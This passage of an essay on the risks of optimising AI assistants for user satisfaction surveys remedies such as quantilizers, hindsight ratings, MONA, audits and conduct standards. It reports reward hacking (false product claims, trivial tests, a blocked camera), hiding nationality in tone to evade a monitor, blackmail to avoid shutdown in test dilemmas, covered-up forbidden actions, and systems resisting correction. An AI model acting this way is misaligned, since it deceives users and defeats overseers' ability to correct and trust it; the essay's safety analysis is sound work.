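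Operators can look for harm that the score doesn't capture, but rare harm is hard to find. Suppose the assistant seriously misleads one user in 10,000, or 1,000 people out of ten million. If the operator investigates 10,000 users at random, it has a 37% chance of finding no cases. It would have to investigate about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Investigators who came across a case, such as a late diagnosis, would still have to recognise that the assistant caused it and that it wasn't just bad luck.

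Companies can overlook faults even in systems they watch closely. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) had a gap relating to known chemical and biological weapons, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but only "somewhat likely" to be if the misalignment is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It considers severe misalignment of that kind very unlikely to exist.

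Better tests would help, but tests can have the same problem as the score. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

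### When people cannot do without the system

Operators may not replace an objective they know is wrong, even if the system would accept a new one. Suppose a hospital network has let the system schedule its staff and allocate its beds for ten years. The people who used to do this have retired, the records are in a form that only the system uses, and patients would die if the network went a month without it.

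A correctable error can become a lasting one as people come to depend on the system. Suppose the faulty objective does 2 units more harm a year than a better one, so that replacing it would prevent 20 units of harm over the ten years its managers consider. The disruption from replacing it would do 5 units of harm at launch, plus 5 more for every year the system has been in use. Replacement is worthwhile for the first three years. After that, it would do more harm than it prevents, so managers who put it off each year, even for good reasons, will lose the chance. These figures are invented, but the pattern requires only that dependence grow faster than the harm.

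Users' attachment to a system can also make it hard to correct. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, and many users were so upset that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI still retired the model from ChatGPT early the next year, so attachment only delayed the change. Money also discourages correction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow or stop development if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin criticized the decision, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, a company under competitive pressure will find it expensive to withdraw a system that its customers rely on.

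Russell calls the extreme case *enfeeblement*, in which people gradually lose the ability to run their own affairs. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Clark quotes, describe a loss of control that comes "not from a violent coup by AIs" but from growing dependence. A satisfaction score would probably not reveal this, because people may be very satisfied with a system that decides everything for them.

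### When an error becomes permanent

Operators can correct an error only if they notice it, agree on what to do and make the change before the damage or the system's position becomes irreversible. If outside evidence takes 18 months to reveal a fault, agreement takes six months and making the change takes one, they can stop any harm that needs more than 25 months to become permanent, but not a system that could secure itself against them in a week.

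Some harm is irreversible even if the system can be corrected. The user with the mole may die even if the company fixes the assistant the next day. Society as a whole can still recover from a fault like that if it reaches a limited number of people before someone finds it. But if the same objective governs nearly everything at once, the error becomes permanent for everyone, because there is no group living under a different objective to compare results with, and no other system is ready to take over.

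Resistance by the system is the most dangerous of the obstacles because it could defeat operators who had noticed the error and were willing to do what fixing it required. It is also the least certain, because it requires a system that plans far ahead for a settled objective, gives no independent weight to correction, and is capable enough to resist successfully. Present systems seem to lack at least that capability. Hidden errors and dependence require much less. A company could run into both with an ordinary chatbot that never resisted correction, if it judged the chatbot only by its users' ratings and let the alternatives disappear.

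## How can satisfaction guide a system without being maximised?

A company that may be unable to correct a wrong satisfaction measure has good reason not to maximise it, but it can still learn from its users' ratings. Researchers have proposed limiting how hard the system optimises, improving the judgements it learns from, using satisfaction only as a check and not in training, and training the system to follow standards of conduct instead. Assistance games, which treat a rating only as evidence of what a person wants, have a similar aim.

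### Choosing a good option instead of the best

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A maximiser would cause the crash if that made slightly more money than anything else. A quantilizer starts from the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would ordinarily take. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

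Suppose the assistant has a million replies that competent human advisers might give, all equally likely. With q at 1%, it picks one of the 10,000 highest-scoring replies at random. Each of those had a one-in-a-million chance before and now has a one-in-10,000 chance, so no reply has become more than 100 times as likely. It follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

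If ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.0001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01. The designers don't have to know what the harm is or how to measure it, as long as they are right that ordinary behaviour rarely causes it. Choosing the best of n drafts has a similar guarantee, because it makes any draft at most n times as likely. The expected harm from sending the best of four drafts is therefore at most four times that from sending the first.

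The welfare lost through this caution depends on the measure's errors. The table shows the average welfare of the chosen option in the earlier example, where each option's score is its true welfare plus an independent error.

| How the system chooses | Errors follow a bell curve | Errors are occasionally huge |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
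| The best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Caution reduces welfare slightly when the measure's errors follow a bell curve, but the least selective rule in the table does best by a wide margin when errors are occasionally huge. A designer who doesn't know which kind of error the measure has could reasonably give up some welfare in the first case to avoid losing nearly all of it in the second.

The guarantee has two weak points. First, it is only as good as the ordinary behaviour the quantilizer starts from. If human advisers flatter people half the time, a quantilizer with q at 1% may flatter them every time. Second, it covers only a single choice. If the assistant quantilizes each of three steps separately, a harmful sequence of steps can become a million times (100³) as likely. Designers can avoid this by having the assistant choose among whole plans, but then they need a trustworthy collection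 of ordinary plans. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a brilliant plan that no ordinary adviser would think of.

The more common KL penalty limits a model's overall departure from its original behaviour, but not the change in the probability of any one action. Suppose the original model would take some harmful action once in a million replies. Raising this to once in a hundred, while keeping the proportions of all other replies the same, makes the action 10,000 times as common but produces a KL divergence of only 0.08. Choosing the best of four replies produces 0.64. A quantilizer with q at 1% could make the action at most 100 times as common.

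### Where should the limit be?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a case for limiting optimisation that doesn't depend on any particular design. It argues that two gaps are unavoidable. A formal objective never captures everything its developers intend, and training never produces a model that fully satisfies the objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops short of the best solution. The paper builds on El-Mhamdi and Hoang's finding that the effect of further optimisation depends on the tail of the error. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can measure that tail or find in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting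 a model's capacity.

This supports having a limit more than it supports any particular limit. A developer who can't locate the breaking point can't tell whether a given limit is safely below it. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law leaves the same question open. Maier and colleagues also call the harmful case "a plausible default", which goes beyond the theorems they cite, since those cover only particular families of distributions.

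Any limit on maximising satisfaction lowers scores that a company's competitors can see. In the bell-curve example, the best of 1,000 options scores about 4.6, while a random choice from the top 1% scores about 3.8. If measurement errors are occasionally huge, the gap is far larger, even though the cautious company's users are better off. Customers and investors who see only the ratings will prefer the rival. A company can stay competitive with a mild limit, such as Meta's rule against versions that beat their predecessors by too much on the reward model. A stricter limit would probably last only if competitors had to accept it too.

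### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

A second approach is to make the ratings more accurate. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how the advice will turn out, and a chatbot can raise the rating by making that prediction more optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed evaluators the likely consequences of a conversation before asking them to judge it.

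Their main experiment used an imaginary shop where a chatbot knew the features of three products and the customer did not. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score was 1. A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. For one version of the chatbot, the model judged the conversations as soon as they ended. For the other, the model first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the purchase met the customer's need.

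With more training on immediate judgements, the chatbot's ratings rose but its customers did worse. It learned to falsely claim that products had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people, who rated the chatbot twice on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
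| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Companies usually collect the data in the first row, which shows almost no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that helped them. Training on judgements made after the outcome also helped a little beyond shopping. On a standard set of tests for made-up information, it raised the model's average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate judgements lowered it to 0.43.

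The simulation can be imperfect as long as it doesn't see what the chatbot told the customer, which could make its predictions too optimistic. To judge the false reassurance about the mole, an evaluator would need to see a realistic range of outcomes for people who ignore a changing mole, with each outcome as common as it is in life, but wouldn't need to know what happened to this user. However, the experiment's outcomes were simple facts about a product. Nobody has a reliable simulation of how three years with a flattering assistant affects someone's friendships, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need something more elaborate.

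Simulating consequences lets a company ask people for their judgement before the system has changed them. If the company waits for real consequences instead, Bob the believer will approve in hindsight of the conspiracy content that converted him. A simulation might also put Derek off poetry, if it showed him how much he would hate the life.

### Approving plans in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite view of consequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it, so a system can learn to prepare the ground now for a high rating later. They train the system to maximise only

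r = rᴵ + rᴬ

at each step, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for what follows. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what actually happens. Later rewards don't count, so a step that pays off through a strategy the overseer doesn't understand earns nothing extra. Such a system would have no reason to convert Bob for the sake of the ratings he would give afterwards. Unlike a purely short-sighted system, it would also avoid clickbait if the overseer foresaw that users would come to distrust it.

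The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three small experiments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code would pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward but wrote better programs, according to separate tests that neither model had seen. In the third experiment, an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera watching the hole so that it could score with two boxes.

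In the second test, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but made better decisions than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it was passing that information on through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an English teacher with identical figures as a cause for concern. The MONA model did about as well as it could without using nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid it. They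 think the model tended not to mention nationality from the start, so the monitor may not have caused it to encode nationality.

MONA reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that their method would hardly ever produce such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. The assistant could still flatter users in a single reply, and training could still reward it for making a plan sound better to the overseer than it is.

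Farquhar and colleagues criticise the use of hindsight, including in RLHS. When they based approval on what happened after a second, frozen model finished the loan task, the first model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, which swayed the second. This is a weakness of hindsight, but judging consequences and approving plans in advance address different failures. Judging consequences works well for a single piece of advice whose results someone can check or simulate, which describes most of the assistant's work. Approving plans in advance is safer for a system that could spend years manipulating the outcomes its evaluators rely on to make its results look good.

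### Using satisfaction as an audit

The company could train the assistant on something other than satisfaction, such as whether its answers are correct, and survey a random sample of users after release. A fall in satisfaction would then be a warning that something had gone wrong. A high score would also be better evidence about the assistant than it is now, because the assistant would not have learned to inflate it during training.

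This independence is easy to lose. Suppose half of all candidate versions pass the audit, and the company develops the next round from one that passed. By the same reasoning as for the quantilizer, passing can make a hidden trait such as flattery at most twice as common. After ten rounds, the trait could be up to 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as common. If the company instead picks the highest scorer of ten versions each round, the limit after ten rounds is ten billion times. These are worst cases, but they show how a company can optimise a measure without putting it in a training objective. Its engineers will also learn which changes tend to please users in the survey and propose more of them.

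Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas made the models behave better on this test but not on separate audits. The researchers warn that training aimed at the test in this way makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

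Automated research could make audits unreliable sooner. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without supervision to improve other models' scores on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, and succeeded on all ten. The improvements may be real, but Anthropic cautions that even its broader auditing tool measures only "proxies for real-world misalignment". An automated researcher can try many more fixes than a human team, so it has more chances to find one that improves only the score.

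An audited system may also notice that it is being audited. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. A satisfaction survey is harder to detect, because it covers real conversations and the company can choose whom to ask after they end. The company could keep the audit useful for longer by changing the questions and telling its engineers only whether a version passed. When a version fails, the engineers should use other evidence to find the cause and fix it, instead of trying variations until one passes. These steps can't keep the audit useful forever, because any result the company acts on also gives it some information about how to pass.

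### Standards of conduct instead of satisfaction

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant. Similarly, a doctor who hears about a changing mole should recommend an examination whether or not this pleases the patient. The paper considers preferences a poor foundation because people construct them from deeper reasons and values, change them over time, and cannot always weigh one value against another. It proposes that everyone with a stake in a system's role should help negotiate its standards. Different systems would have different standards, so no single objective would have to be right for everyone.

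Users' judgements would still matter, but users would answer narrower questions. Tan and colleagues criticise developers for treating a judgement about a particular norm as an overall preference. If honesty is the standard, "Was the assistant honest about the risks?" is a better question than "How satisfied are you?" A standard also usually requires only a sufficient amount of something, so a system that has met it gains nothing by going to extremes. That advantage disappears if developers train a reward model to score how well replies meet the standard and then maximise the score.

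People will also disagree about the standards, and so far companies have mostly written them alone, as Anthropic and Microsoft did. Tan and colleagues describe their arguments as a research agenda, not a decisive case. There is more evidence on whether a model can learn such standards well enough to apply them in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues found that, at least in some cases, training a model on examples of good behaviour reduces misbehaviour more when the examples explain the reasons for that behaviour. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas like those in their test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

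They then tried examples less like the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These examples worked as well as the larger set, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was about blackmail.

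Kutasov and colleagues also found that the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training used tasks meant to make the model harmless, not tasks that rewarded it for pleasing people. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit rewards if its training encouraged it to do so. A company that taught its assistant to be honest and then trained it hard on satisfaction ratings could therefore undo much of the honesty training.

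Anthropic's researchers have since given a more pessimistic account. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The forum post *Returning to ARC* similarly argues that developers have "only very crude tools" for controlling how models generalise. It offers a guess of 20–30% for the chance that existing alignment and control methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

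These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempts also generalised poorly, and they got their best results by trying many kinds of training text and checking each against tests that did not resemble it. That is encouraging for a company with good independent tests, but much less so for standards that matter mainly in situations nobody can test, such as when a system could successfully refuse correction.

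### How the approaches compare

None of the four approaches meets all three demands on a satisfaction objective by itself.

| Approach | Tracks welfare in new situations | Withstands manipulation | Lets operators notice and fix errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting optimisation | Mostly avoids new situations | Limits how much more common manipulation can become | Makes errors milder but doesn't reveal them |
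| Improving the judgement | As far as someone can simulate or foresee the results | Hindsight weakens flattery, and approval in advance removes the reward for long schemes | Hindsight exposes some errors, and approval in advance keeps plans understandable |
| Satisfaction as an audit | Gives no guidance, only warnings | Well, until repeated selection wears it out | Its main strength |
| Standards of conduct | Depends on how training generalises | Can forbid manipulation, if the training holds | Can require the system to accept correction |

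Most of these approaches can be combined, but improving the judgement competes with auditing for the same data. If the company trains its assistant on ratings that people give after seeing the consequences, those ratings are no longer an independent check. Surveying a different group of users wouldn't solve this, because both groups are likely to have the same weaknesses. The company would have to audit something it hadn't used in training, such as late diagnoses, tax penalties or how satisfied its users are with their friends.
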